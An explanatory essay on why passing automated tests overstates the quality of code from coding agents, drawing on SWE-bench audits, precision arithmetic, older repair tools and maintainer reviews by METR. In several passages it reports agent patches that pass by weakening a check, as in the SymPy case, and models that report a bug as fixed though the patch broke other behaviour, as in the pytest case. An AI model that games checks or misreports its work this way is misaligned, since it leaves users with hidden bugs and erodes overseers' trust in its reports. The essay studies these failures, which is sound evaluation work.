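# Why passing automated tests is weaker evidence of good work than it appears

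## What a passing test suite shows and why delegation relies on it

An automated test is code that runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with what they should be. Programmers have used such tests for decades, mostly to catch their own mistakes before users encountered them. People now also hand whole programming tasks to coding agents, which are AI models that read, edit and run code over many steps without a person directing each one, and they often keep or discard the result according to whether the tests pass. Test results also determine the scores on public comparisons of coding agents, and AI companies use them in training to decide which behaviour a model should repeat.

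### A function and two tests

The function below should report whether a year is a leap year. Two tests follow it.

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

def test_leap_year():
    assert is_leap_year(2024) == True

def test_ordinary_year():
    assert is_leap_year(2023) == False
```

The function returns true when the year is divisible by 4. Each test calls it on one year, and the assertion, the line beginning with `assert`, compares the result with the answer the programmer expects. If the two match, the test passes. Otherwise it fails and the programmer gets an error report. Testers use "oracle" to mean the part of a test that decides whether the observed behaviour is right, usually the assertion. A test suite is a set of such tests. This one has two, and both pass in well under a second.

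The function is still wrong, because it returns true for 1900, which was not a leap year. Century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. Adding more tests may not expose the error. The function is correct for every year from 1901 to 2099, so a programmer could write a test for each of those 199 years and all of them would pass.

The computer scientist Edsger W. Dijkstra said at a NATO conference in 1969 that testing shows "the presence, not the absence of bugs". A failed test proves that something is wrong, in the code or in the test, but a passed test proves only that the program did what the tester expected on the inputs tried. As the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, Dijkstra knew that there is an exception when a function has a finite set of inputs, because testing every one of them does prove it correct. Few useful programs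 are small enough for that. A function that adds two 64-bit integers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. A leap-year function is easier to test fully, since a computer can try every year up to 10,000 in a moment. But each of those tests needs a correct answer to compare with, and a programmer who believes that every year divisible by 4 is a leap year will write a test that expects 1900 to be one.

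The leap-year function is a false pass, which means the checker accepts it although it does not meet the real requirement. The opposite error is a false fail, where the checker rejects work that does meet the requirement.

### How SWE-bench decides that an agent fixed a bug

Much of the public evidence about coding agents comes from one grading procedure. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) built a benchmark from the history of 12 popular open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Users of these projects file "issues" to report bugs or request features. Someone then proposes a change, called a pull request, and a project maintainer decides whether to merge it. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They ran those tests with and without the human fix and kept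 only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

Grading goes like this:

1. The agent gets the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the human fix. It does not see the tests that will grade it (hidden tests).
2. The agent edits the code, and its edits become a patch.
3. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass with the human fix, so they check whether the bug is gone. "Pass-to-pass" tests pass both before and after the human fix, so they check whether the agent broke something that used to work.
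4. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes.

According to *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), the official protocol counts a partial fix, a fix that breaks another feature and the lack of a valid patch equally as failures.

The rule is strict, but the tests can cover little. In 60% of tasks, a single fail-to-pass test is the only check that the bug is gone, while the other 40% have two or more such tests. A median of 51 further tests per task cover existing behaviour. In the benchmark's later "Verified" subset, these come only from the test files that the human fix touched (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*), so damage elsewhere in the project goes unnoticed.

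The AI company OpenAI created that subset by paying software developers to screen the tasks, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives one of them as an example of a good task. A user of SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra, had reported that a function called `kernS` crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The fail-to-pass test runs `kernS` on that expression and checks that it returns the right expression. The developers gave the test their best rating because any correct fix would pass it. This rules out false fails but does much less to prevent false passes. A patch that fixed this expression but gave wrong results for similar ones would also pass, unless a pass-to-pass test happened to cover them. The screening had no separate rating for this problem. OpenAI asked the developers whether the tests "filter out valid solutions", and they could use a free-text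 field to say that a test was too easy to satisfy.

False fails were also a real problem. In another task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn pointed out that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The hidden test required a deprecation warning in the exact words the maintainers had settled on in a discussion the agent could not read, so nearly any sensible repair would fail. Screening did not remove all such cases. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers audited 138 tasks that a strong model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. The company stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor with the same kind of grader. Months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of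 that benchmark's tasks were also broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others were so sparse that incomplete fixes could pass.

### The verification-cost account

Jimenez and colleagues chose programming partly because running tests makes answers easy to verify. In 2025 the AI researchers Jason Wei and Andrej Karpathy argued more generally that AI advances fastest on tasks whose results are easy to verify.

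Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, observes that some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Others are harder to check, since verifying every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes a minute to propose but years to evaluate. Preparation can make checking easier. Reading a stranger's code to see whether it is correct is tedious, but anyone who has "test cases with ample coverage" can check a solution quickly. From this Wei derives a "verifier's law", which holds that how easy it is to train AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei considers a task verifiable to the extent that people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the quality of the solution, and the check can rank solutions as better or worse.

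Karpathy (2025), in *Verifiability*, reaches nearly the same conclusion through a comparison with the 1980s. People could forecast which jobs computers would take over then by asking whether someone could specify the job as explicit rules. For neural networks, the question is whether someone can verify the result, because then a network can practise. Practice needs an environment that is "resettable" (a new attempt can start from scratch), "efficient" (the network can make many attempts) and "rewardable" (some automatic process scores each attempt).

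Both versions rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to do what scored well. When an automatic checker such as a test suite does the scoring, this is called training on verifiable rewards. Code suits this training unusually well because maintainers have already written large test suites for their own purposes. A computer can also restore a project to its starting state in moments, run thousands of copies in parallel, and grade them all without human review.

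Scores have risen, as the account predicts. Claude 2, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues first tested, resolved 1.96% of the original tasks in 2023. By early 2026 the record on the Verified subset was 80.9%, and the leading score on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. These gains support the account less than they appear to. The Verified subset is a screened set of tasks, so its scores are not directly comparable with those on the original set, and OpenAI found that every leading model it probed could reproduce some of the human fixes or task texts from memory. More importantly, the scores count passed tests. They show that models got better at passing, which the account says training on tests will produce, but other evidence is needed to show how much the work improved. Karpathy has also since qualified the account. In a 2026 talk, published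 as *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, he attributed models' uneven abilities to some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care", since companies build more training environments where they see money.

Delegating a task is worthwhile only if checking the result takes less work than doing the task, and if the mistakes that slip through are not too serious. Checking can take just as long, as in Wei's example of following someone else's data-processing program closely enough to be sure that it works. A test suite reduces this work, because each check after the first run takes almost no effort. The software researcher Martin Monperrus puts the case for automatic checks as a rule, "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". A model can produce changes faster than any person can read them. Karpathy's own habits changed around December 2025, when agents began returning code that was fine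 so consistently that Karpathy could not remember the last correction. The talk's summary describes programmers delegating "macro actions", such as building a feature, or writing tests, running them and fixing what fails.

### A cheap check can measure the wrong thing

Most of the conditions in this account, including speed, scale, "resettable" and "efficient", concern how easy and cheap a check is to run. That is no evidence of its validity, meaning whether it measures the right thing. Anyone can run the leap-year suite a million times in parallel for a fraction of a cent, and it will accept the faulty function every time. Repetition averages out random error, but this error is systematic, so repeating the check doesn't reduce it.

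Wei requires validity, under the name "low noise", and the test cases in the coding example must have "ample coverage". The word "noise" is slightly misleading because it suggests random error, while the main problem with a test suite is that it misses the same things on every run. Karpathy's "rewardable" is a weaker requirement, since a process can meet it by scoring each attempt, even if it scores them badly. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy called the reward functions in this kind of training "objective (non-gameable)". Test results are objective in the sense that the same code normally gets the same result whoever runs it, but the claim that they can't be gamed needs separate evidence.

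Two of these writers' examples show the gap between passing a check and being good work. Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working properly. A layperson can see that the photos load, but can't tell from a quick look whether the site stores passwords safely. Karpathy describes an agent that built the payment system for a small app. It credited purchases by matching the email address on the payment to the one on the user's account, but some people use different addresses for the two. Anyone who tried it with the same address for both would have seen it work.

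Wei's list already includes validity, so a defender of the account could fairly reply that software with poor tests isn't very verifiable and that the law still holds. But the account is attractive in practice because people can see that tests are easy to run and conclude that programming is safe to delegate. On this reading, someone has to find out how good the tests are first.

### How much a pass should raise confidence

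The useful quantity is the precision of a pass, meaning the share of accepted work that really meets the requirement. It depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of attempts that are right, s the chance that right work passes, and f the chance that wrong work passes. Then

precision = p·s / (p·s + (1−p)·f)

The numerator counts correct attempts that pass, and the denominator counts all attempts that pass. Suppose the suite passes every correct attempt (s = 1) and one in five wrong ones (f = 0.2). If 60 of every 100 attempts are correct, all 60 pass, and so do 8 of the 40 wrong ones. Precision is then 60 out of 68, or 88%. If the agent gets harder work and only 20 of every 100 attempts are correct, those 20 pass along with 16 of the 80 wrong ones, and precision drops to 20 out of 36, or 56%.

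| Right attempts per 100 | Right work that passes | Wrong work that passes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 2 | 98% |
| 60 | 60 | 8 | 88% |
| 20 | 20 | 16 | 56% |
| 5 | 5 | 19 | 21% |

The suite is identical in every row. A pass multiplies the odds that the work is right by s/f, which is five here, but if those odds were low before the tests, they can still be low afterward. To bring precision back to 88% on the harder work, the suite would have to pass only one wrong attempt in thirty. False fails also lower precision. If the tests are so strict that half the right work fails (s = 0.5) and they catch no more of the wrong work, precision on the harder tasks falls to 38%.

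The pass rate is misleading in the same way. On the harder tasks, 36% of attempts pass the tests. Someone reading a leaderboard would take that as the success rate, but the true rate is 20%.

Holding f at 0.2 throughout the table is a simplification, because f depends on the suite and the kind of mistakes in the work. Almost any test catches a crash, but most miss a plausible misreading of the century rule. Harder tasks probably leave more room for mistakes that tests miss, and an agent that can run the tests and try again will remove the failures it can see. So f may well rise where p falls.

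Published figures for false passes often don't measure f. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, and these rejected 19.78% of 11,041 patches that the original tests had accepted. That figure is a share of the passes, so it estimates one minus precision. In the table, f is 20% in both the second and third rows, but this share rises from 12% to 44%.

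## Wrong behaviour that the tests do not detect

A test exposes an error only if it runs the faulty code on an input where the error changes the result, and then rejects that result. When wrong code passes, it is often because nobody thought of such an input or nobody ran the test that would have failed. Sometimes the right test does run, but its assertion accepts the wrong behaviour.

### Inputs that no test tries

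`PolyFit`, a function in the Python plotting library seaborn, fits a curve to pairs of x and y values. One SWE-bench task asks the agent to make it cope with missing values. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, examined a patch by an IBM agent that had passed this task. Its central step, slightly simplified, is:

```python
xs = data["x"].dropna()
ys = data["y"].dropna()
if len(xs) != len(ys):
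    raise ValueError("x and y differ in length")
```

The `dropna` call removes missing values. The patch cleans each column separately and stops with an error if the columns end up with different lengths. In the hidden test, x and y are missing in the same rows, so the lengths match and the patch passes. Yu and colleagues added a test in which only x has gaps. In simplified form, the data look like this:

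```python
# original test: both values missing in the same row
x = [1, 2, nan, 4, 5]
y = [2, 4, nan, 8, 10]

# added test: only x missing
x = [1, 2, nan, 4, 5]
y = [2, 4, 6, 8, 10]
```

The patch finds four x values and five y values in the added data, and raises the error. A correct repair drops every row missing either value and fits a curve to the rest.

The patch also has a worse fault, which even the added test would not detect. Suppose x is missing in the second row and y in the fourth. Each column then has four values left, so there is no error, and the user gets a plausible curve with no warning. But the function pairs the remaining x values (1, 3, 4, 5) with the remaining y values (2, 4, 6, 10) in order, so it matches 3 with 4 and 4 with 6, although neither pair is in the data.

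Tests can miss errors even when they try many inputs, if those inputs are too alike. KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write small programs for graphics chips, compares each program's output with that of a reference program on randomly generated inputs. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that these inputs were not varied enough, and that the benchmark overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

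### Tests that the grader leaves out

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human fix changed, so it can miss errors that the project's other tests would catch. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) took the 877 patches with which three coding agents had passed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and ran all of the project's test files on each one. They discarded tests that gave inconsistent results on the human fix, and ignored failures that concerned only coding conventions, such as stray spaces at the end of a line. They found that 68 patches (7.8%) failed at least one test that the human fix passed. Counting these as failures would lower the agents' scores by 4.5 percentage points on average.

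One of the 68 was a patch for Django, a framework for building websites. The issue was a request to store session data in an older format when a certain setting was on. The agent's patch changed the format, but apparently to one that Django's existing decoding function could not read. The project had a test for that function, in a file that the human fix had not changed.

*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a similar case in pytest, a tool for running Python tests. Pytest lets a programmer ask for a recorded warning by its class. The old code returned a warning if it belonged to that class or any subclass (`issubclass(w.category, cls)`). Two models changed this to require the exact class (`w.category is cls`). Their patches passed both tests selected for the task, and the models reported the bug as fixed. But with these patches, a programmer who asks for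 any warning no longer gets a `UserWarning`, and pytest's own wider test suite catches this.

This kind of false pass is the easiest to prevent. Wang and colleagues recommend running all of a project's tests by default, though this takes longer and requires sorting out some unreliable or irrelevant tests.

Even when a test fails, the grader can also miss the failure. SWE-bench's grader searches the printed log for test names to determine which tests passed. Yu and colleagues found that it misread entries that ran over two lines. In one Django task, it recorded "Regression for #9362" as a test name. Such mistakes affected the records for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On that benchmark, a corrected grader found 79 wrong patches that the original had counted as passes.

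### Assertions that something else satisfies

Programs often hold output in memory for a while before sending it on. Calling `flush` sends it at once, which matters when a slow command prints "Working..." and the user should see that before the work is over. Django wraps the output of its commands in an object called `OutputWrapper`, and a bug report noted that calling `flush` on the wrapper did nothing to the stream underneath. The natural repair gives the wrapper a method that passes the call on:

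```python
def flush(self):
    if hasattr(self._out, "flush"):
        self._out.flush()
```

In Gao's experiments, the model Devstral Small 2 wrote a repair of this kind. Another model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, left `flush` alone and added a line to the wrapper's `write` method, simplified here:

```python
def write(self, msg):
    self._out.write(msg)
    self._out.flush()      # added
```

Both repairs passed Django's official test, which in outline does this:

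```python
stdout.write("Working...")
stdout.flush()
stdout.write("OK")
assert underlying_flush.called
```

Here `underlying_flush` is a mock, a stand-in object that records the calls made to it, and `called` is true if there has been at least one call. With Qwen's patch, each `write` triggers a call. The explicit `stdout.flush()` in the middle still has no effect, but the assertion holds wherever the call came from. Gao traced the calls and found two from the writes and none from the explicit flush. A stricter test clears the record first:

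```python
stdout.write("Working...")
underlying_flush.reset_mock()
stdout.flush()
assert underlying_flush.called
```

Qwen's patch fails this test, while Devstral's repair and the official one pass.

Qwen's patch makes "Working..." appear at once, which is what the user wanted. But it also raises an exception when writing to an output object that has a `write` method and no `flush` method. Django accepted such objects before the patch.

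The original assertion was weaker still, because Python flushes a stream when it discards the object, and that flush also counts as a call. When Gao deleted the line `stdout.flush()` from the test, all the repaired versions, including the official one, still passed. Their results therefore did not depend on whether the test called the method it was meant to check. This example covers one bug and one faulty patch, so it doesn't show how common such assertions are.

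### Tests that require the bug

Sometimes a test's expected answer is wrong. Flipt is an open-source tool for switching software features on and off according to rules. Its developers added a rule called "is not one of" but mistakenly made it behave like "is one of". Their test repeated the mistake by requiring the answer false for the value 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4, although 3 is not in the list. They later corrected the error, but SWE-Bench Pro contains a task built from the original change and test, and an agent can pass that test only by repeating the mistake.

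Comparing an agent's patch with the human fix to find false passes carries the same risk, because the comparison treats the human fix as the standard for correct behaviour. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of 77 such differences by hand and found that two came from changes in the human fix that were unrelated to the issue.

### Automatic repair before language models

Researchers ran into false passes well before language models could write useful patches. GenProg, a repair tool from the early 2010s, randomly deleted code from a faulty program or copied code from elsewhere in the same program. It kept the variants that passed the most tests and edited them further until one passed every test. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real C programs.

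Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined GenProg's patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of the patches produced the right output even on the test suite's inputs. Some tests checked only whether the program ended with exit code 0, which signals a normal finish, so a program that stopped early and printed nothing could pass. Once the researchers required correct output, 110 patches still passed, but 104 of these amounted to deleting functionality, either by removing code or by inserting a command to return or exit early. GenProg had correctly fixed 2 of the 105 bugs.

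Qi and colleagues built a tool called Kali, which could only remove functionality, to show how weak the tests were. Kali passed the tests on 27 bugs, compared with 18 for GenProg, but correctly fixed only 3. When the researchers wrote stronger tests and reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched incorrectly, it produced no patches.

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, a study by Smith, Barr and colleagues from the same year, shows that the problem was not limited to bad test scripts. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs that students had written for an introductory course. Each program had two independent test suites, so they could use one to build a patch and the other to judge it. Patches often passed the first suite but broke behaviour that only the second one checked, which is called overfitting in machine learning. One of the two patching tools they tested often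 made a program worse if it already passed most of its tests. The students also overfitted when they fixed their own programs. The programs were only 13 to 24 lines long, so the rates may not carry over to large projects.

GenProg used the tests to search for a patch, whereas an agent on SWE-bench has no direct way of fitting its patch to the hidden tests, and a much larger share of its passing patches are correct. But some passing patches still remove a safeguard instead of repairing it. The algebra library SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, and a bug made it reject ordinary points as well when a setting called `evaluate` was off. Wang and colleagues found that one agent's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off. This removed the unwanted error but also made SymPy accept points with imaginary coordinates, a case that the hidden tests did not cover.

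### How often passing patches are wrong

Running all of a project's tests finds only errors that someone has already written a test for. To look for others, Wang and colleagues gave a language model the agent's patch, the human fix and the surrounding code, and asked it for tests that one version would pass and the other fail. They ran each such test 20 times per version to exclude unreliable ones. For 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%, at least one test showed a difference in behaviour.

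A difference isn't necessarily an error, so they inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right, and could not decide about the other 51 because the issue did not specify what should happen in the situation the test created. Half of the wrong patches fixed the issue but broke existing behaviour. Six fixed only part of the issue, three contained harmful unrelated changes, and two had plain coding errors. Running all the project's tests would have caught only 11 of the 22.

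An estimated 11% of passing patches were wrong, assuming the same proportion applies to all 260 patches and adding the wrong ones that only the project's own tests had caught. If all 51 undecided cases were wrong, the estimate would rise to about 31%.

Yu and colleagues also had a language model write extra tests, ran them on both the human fix and the agents' patches, and reviewed by hand the cases where the results differed. They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests, 23 of them in SWE-bench Lite (a 300-task subset) and 26 in Verified, with some tasks in both. On those tasks, 28.4% of the passing patches in Lite and 15.7% in Verified were wrong. These percentages exclude tasks where the method found no weakness, so they are not error rates for all passing patches.

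| Audit | Passing patches examined | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, all project tests | 877, from three agents on Verified | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, comparison with the human fix | The same 877, estimated from a sample of 77 | 11% |
| Yu and colleagues, Lite | 599, on 23 tasks with weak tests | 28.4% |
| Yu and colleagues, Verified | 584, on 26 tasks with weak tests | 15.7% |

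The effect on the leaderboard was much smaller than the last two rows suggest. With the extra tests and the corrected grader, the ten highest-scoring agents on Verified lost between 0.6 and 1.4 points each. Their scores were so close that this still reordered some of them. Amazon's agent had led an agent called devlo by 55.0% to 54.2%, and both ended on 53.6%.

I would treat 7.8% as a minimum for the three agents that Wang and colleagues studied, and 11% as a rough central estimate. SWE-ABS used stronger tests and rejected about a fifth of passing patches from a later set of agents, which suggests that a more thorough search finds more errors. Each of these methods misses errors that its tests do not trigger. They can also wrongly reject a patch because it behaves differently from the human fix, even if nobody had ruled that behaviour out.

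### Correct work that the tests reject

Audits that look for both kinds of error have tended to find more false fails than false passes, although some were designed in ways that favour this result. In OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description did not mention. For example, one test file for the code checker Pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that uses another name fails before any test runs. In a further 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three. Because the engineers reviewed only tasks that a strong model kept failing, they were unlikely to find tests that were too easy to pass.

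In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher reviewed the flagged tasks, and five engineers separately reviewed each one. The agents found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). Tests that checked too little, and so could let incomplete work through, were the main problem in only 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. The filter drew partly on records of failed attempts, so this audit too may have undercounted lax tests. OpenAI reports that the two reviews disagreed most about this category.

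The company Datacurve took 30 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 30 from its own benchmark, DeepSWE, had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, and used a language model to judge whether each patch solved the problem. According to VentureBeat, SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. Datacurve has an interest in this comparison, and the language model's mistakes affect all four figures. With only 30 tasks per benchmark, a few unusual tasks could also shift the rates considerably.

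If those rates hold for SWE-Bench Pro as a whole, correct work has a 0.76 chance of passing (s) and wrong work has a 0.085 chance (f). The formula for precision shows how these rates would distort scores.

| Attempts that are really right | Attempts that pass | Precision of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 50% |
| 26% | 26% | 76% |
| 50% | 42% | 90% |
| 75% | 59% | 96% |

The benchmark's score would be too high for an agent that gets 10% of its attempts right and too low for one that gets 75% right. At about 26%, the score would be accurate because the wrong patches that pass offset the correct ones that fail. A quarter of the passing patches would still be wrong, so an accurate score doesn't guarantee that any particular passing patch is correct.

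On SWE-bench Verified, it is less clear whether the larger error is accepting wrong fixes or rejecting correct ones. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two language models judge whether each task's tests might reject a reasonable correct fix, and both flagged 117 of the 500 tasks. One flagged task is to stop Django from crashing when someone submits an extremely large date, but its test requires the exact output "0-0-0", which does not appear in the issue. The 30 best submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the others.

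Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests for the 117 tasks and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% now passed, which would add between 33 and 60 solved tasks to each submission. Some of those patches are probably wrong, because loosening a test can also let bad work through. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had objected to, 29% of the failed patches passed. The stronger tests in SWE-ABS, also applied to 30 leading submissions, would remove about 73 solved tasks from each on average. The two corrections are similar in size but opposite in direction, so the published scores might be roughly right overall but wrong about many individual tasks.

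For someone deciding whether to use a patch, a false fail wastes correct work or leads to a search for a bug that isn't there, while a false pass puts a real bug into the product.

### Why code coverage is a poor guide

Programmers who want to know how good a test suite is often look at its code coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. Some tools count branches instead, meaning the different paths that the program can take at each decision. Coverage is easy to measure and produces a single percentage, but a line can run without anything checking its result:

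```python
def price_after_discount(price, percent):
    return price - price * percent / 10     # should be / 100

def test_it_runs():
    price_after_discount(50, 20)

def test_no_discount():
    assert price_after_discount(50, 0) == 50
```

Both tests pass, and each gives the function 100% coverage. `test_it_runs` has no assertion, so it fails only if the function crashes. `test_no_discount` checks the result, but only for a discount of zero, where the error has no effect. For a 20% discount on a price of 50, the function returns −50 instead of 40.

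Like `test_it_runs`, the tests that accepted GenProg's patches on the exit code alone could run a large part of a program without checking its output. The function relu, which Zhu and colleagues mention, illustrates the weakness in `test_no_discount`. It returns a positive number unchanged and returns zero otherwise. If all the test inputs are negative, a program that always returns zero will pass, with full coverage and a correct assertion on every result.

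Coverage also does not detect missing code. The leap-year function at the start has one line, which every test runs, so its coverage is complete even though it lacks the rule for century years. Likewise, a patch that fixes only part of an issue can have full coverage.

Low coverage is more informative than high coverage, because it points to code that the tests never run. For `PolyFit`, a coverage report on the agent's patch would have marked the line that raises the error for columns of different lengths, because the original test did not run it. A reviewer could then have asked when that error would occur.

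The experiments on student programs support this limited use. Smith and colleagues found that a repair tool's patches did better on independent tests when the tool worked with a higher-coverage suite. But they also found that patches built with the course instructor's tests were better than those built with suites, generated mostly by a program, that ran every branch of a correct reference solution. The instructor had worked from the written requirements and chosen an input for each type of case.

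There is less evidence from large projects. Wang and colleagues tried two existing tools that generate tests to raise coverage, and neither found a difference between the agent's patch and the human fix in any of 133 cases. Their own method, which looks for differences directly, found them in 56. Much of this gap arose because the two tools often failed to work on these projects, with one producing tests for only 3 of the patches and the other for 40. Still, none of the tests for those 40 patches revealed a difference. Mutation testing is a more direct way to judge a test suite. A tool plants small errors in the code and counts how many make a test fail.

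## Unstated requirements and the standards of project maintainers

Most requests come with requirements that even a test suite covering every input wouldn't check. Some are about how the code is written rather than what it does, and others are about parts of the program that the request doesn't mention.

### What a request leaves out

Suppose a small accounting program exports lists as text files, with a comma between the columns:

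```python
def export_customers(rows):
    return "\n".join(r.name + "," + r.city for r in rows)

def export_suppliers(rows):
    return "\n".join(r.name + "," + r.city for r in rows)
```

A user reports that the customer "Smith, Jones Ltd" takes up two columns in the exported file. The obvious test exports that customer and checks that the name stays in one column. A patch that puts quotation marks around customer names will pass.

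A maintainer would expect more than this. The supplier export has the same bug, so the patch should fix that too, although nobody has reported it. If the program already has a function for quoting text, the patch should call it instead of repeating the logic. It shouldn't reformat the rest of the file, because the reviewer would have to find the repair among dozens of irrelevant changes. And if the project requires a new test and a changelog entry with every bug fix, the patch needs both.

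An ordinary test could catch the supplier bug if someone thought to write one, but not the repeated logic, because the exported file is the same whether the patch calls the existing function or copies it.

People have good reasons for leaving requirements unstated. A user who reports a bug has seen one symptom and may never have read the code. Maintainers don't restate the project's conventions in every issue because the conventions apply to every change. Writing down everything a good contributor would work out from the codebase could take longer than fixing the bug.

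A benchmark can avoid the problem with a very detailed prompt. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, is to write a faster replacement for part of the Python library NetworkX. The prompt lists the features to leave out, requires the replacement to follow Python's equality rules even in odd cases such as `1 == True`, and sets a minimum speed-up of 5,000 times. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) cites this task to argue that models have become very good at following careful specifications, and that most coding benchmarks test this skill. But users increasingly give agents a short, informal request and expect them to infer the rest.

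### A first comparison on 18 tasks

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with human review in August 2025. It took 15 issues from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and 3 from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool, both large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues without seeing the tests, which came from the original human fixes. The agent passed these tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

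METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests. None was ready to merge, not even the four that had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had problems with formatting or type declarations. Two had other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code. One of the four also had a fault in its core behaviour that the hidden tests had missed.

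One of the 18 tasks was to write `sliceGraphemeClusters`, a function that cuts a piece out of a text by counting characters as a reader sees them, so that an emoji made of several codes counts as one. To do this, the function must find out how many such characters the text contains:

```js
// human version
numClusters = numGraphemeClusters( str );

// agent's version
breaks = findAllBreaks( str );
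count = breaks.length + 1;
if ( count === 0 ) {
    return '';
}
```

The human author called an existing function to count the characters. The agent wrote a new function, `findAllBreaks`, to locate the boundaries between characters, and calculated the count from those. It also added a check for a count of zero, even though the line above makes the count at least 1. Neither the extra function nor the useless check affects the result, so a test of the results alone can't detect them.

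METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing pull request mergeable. The original maintainers had averaged 1.3 hours doing these tasks from scratch, so the agent's work could still have saved time, though METR calls the estimates very rough. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and need high standards to stay manageable. The developer of a small private program might have accepted some of the same patches.

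### Maintainers review patches that passed

In March 2026 METR published a larger study in which actual maintainers reviewed the code. Two were from scikit-learn, one from pytest and one from Sphinx, a documentation tool. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR collected patches for those tasks from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches: all 265 that had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 that had failed.

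METR put each patch into a private copy of the project on GitHub, restored to its state at the time of the issue. The maintainers reviewed it as they would any contribution, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They either accepted it or requested changes and gave their main reason. They also estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. They reviewed 47 of the original human patches in the same way.

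Some conditions favoured the agents. METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which had counted against every passing patch in the earlier study, and removed leftover debugging files before the review.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. For the models, the share of tasks with an accepted patch averaged 34.9 percentage points lower than the share with a passing patch. The five models made 475 attempts in all, and 56% passed, so the maintainers would have merged about 21% of all attempts, or 37% of those that passed.

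Because the maintainers also rejected some human work, METR's main result divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose patches were accepted on 34% of tasks therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%. This adjustment reduces the average gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. If a maintainer's approval is the real requirement, the precision of a pass was about 37% before the adjustment and 55% after it. Wang and colleagues, who looked only for wrong behaviour and studied other agents, estimated that 89% of passing patches on this benchmark were correct.

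Not all refusals were about style. The maintainers could say that a patch failed to fix the issue, that it broke other code, or that its quality was too low, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Each of these reasons occurred among patches that had passed the tests, and the mix changed from model to model:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that did not properly fix the issue.
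- With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now passed, and the maintainers refused them only for their quality.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality.
- GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

The third of these changes suggests that quality can improve from one model to the next even when test scores move little.

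The evidence that the gap was widening is weak. Test scores and acceptance rates both rose, but adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly. The standard error is 5.5, so the difference is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. The difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release. For scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

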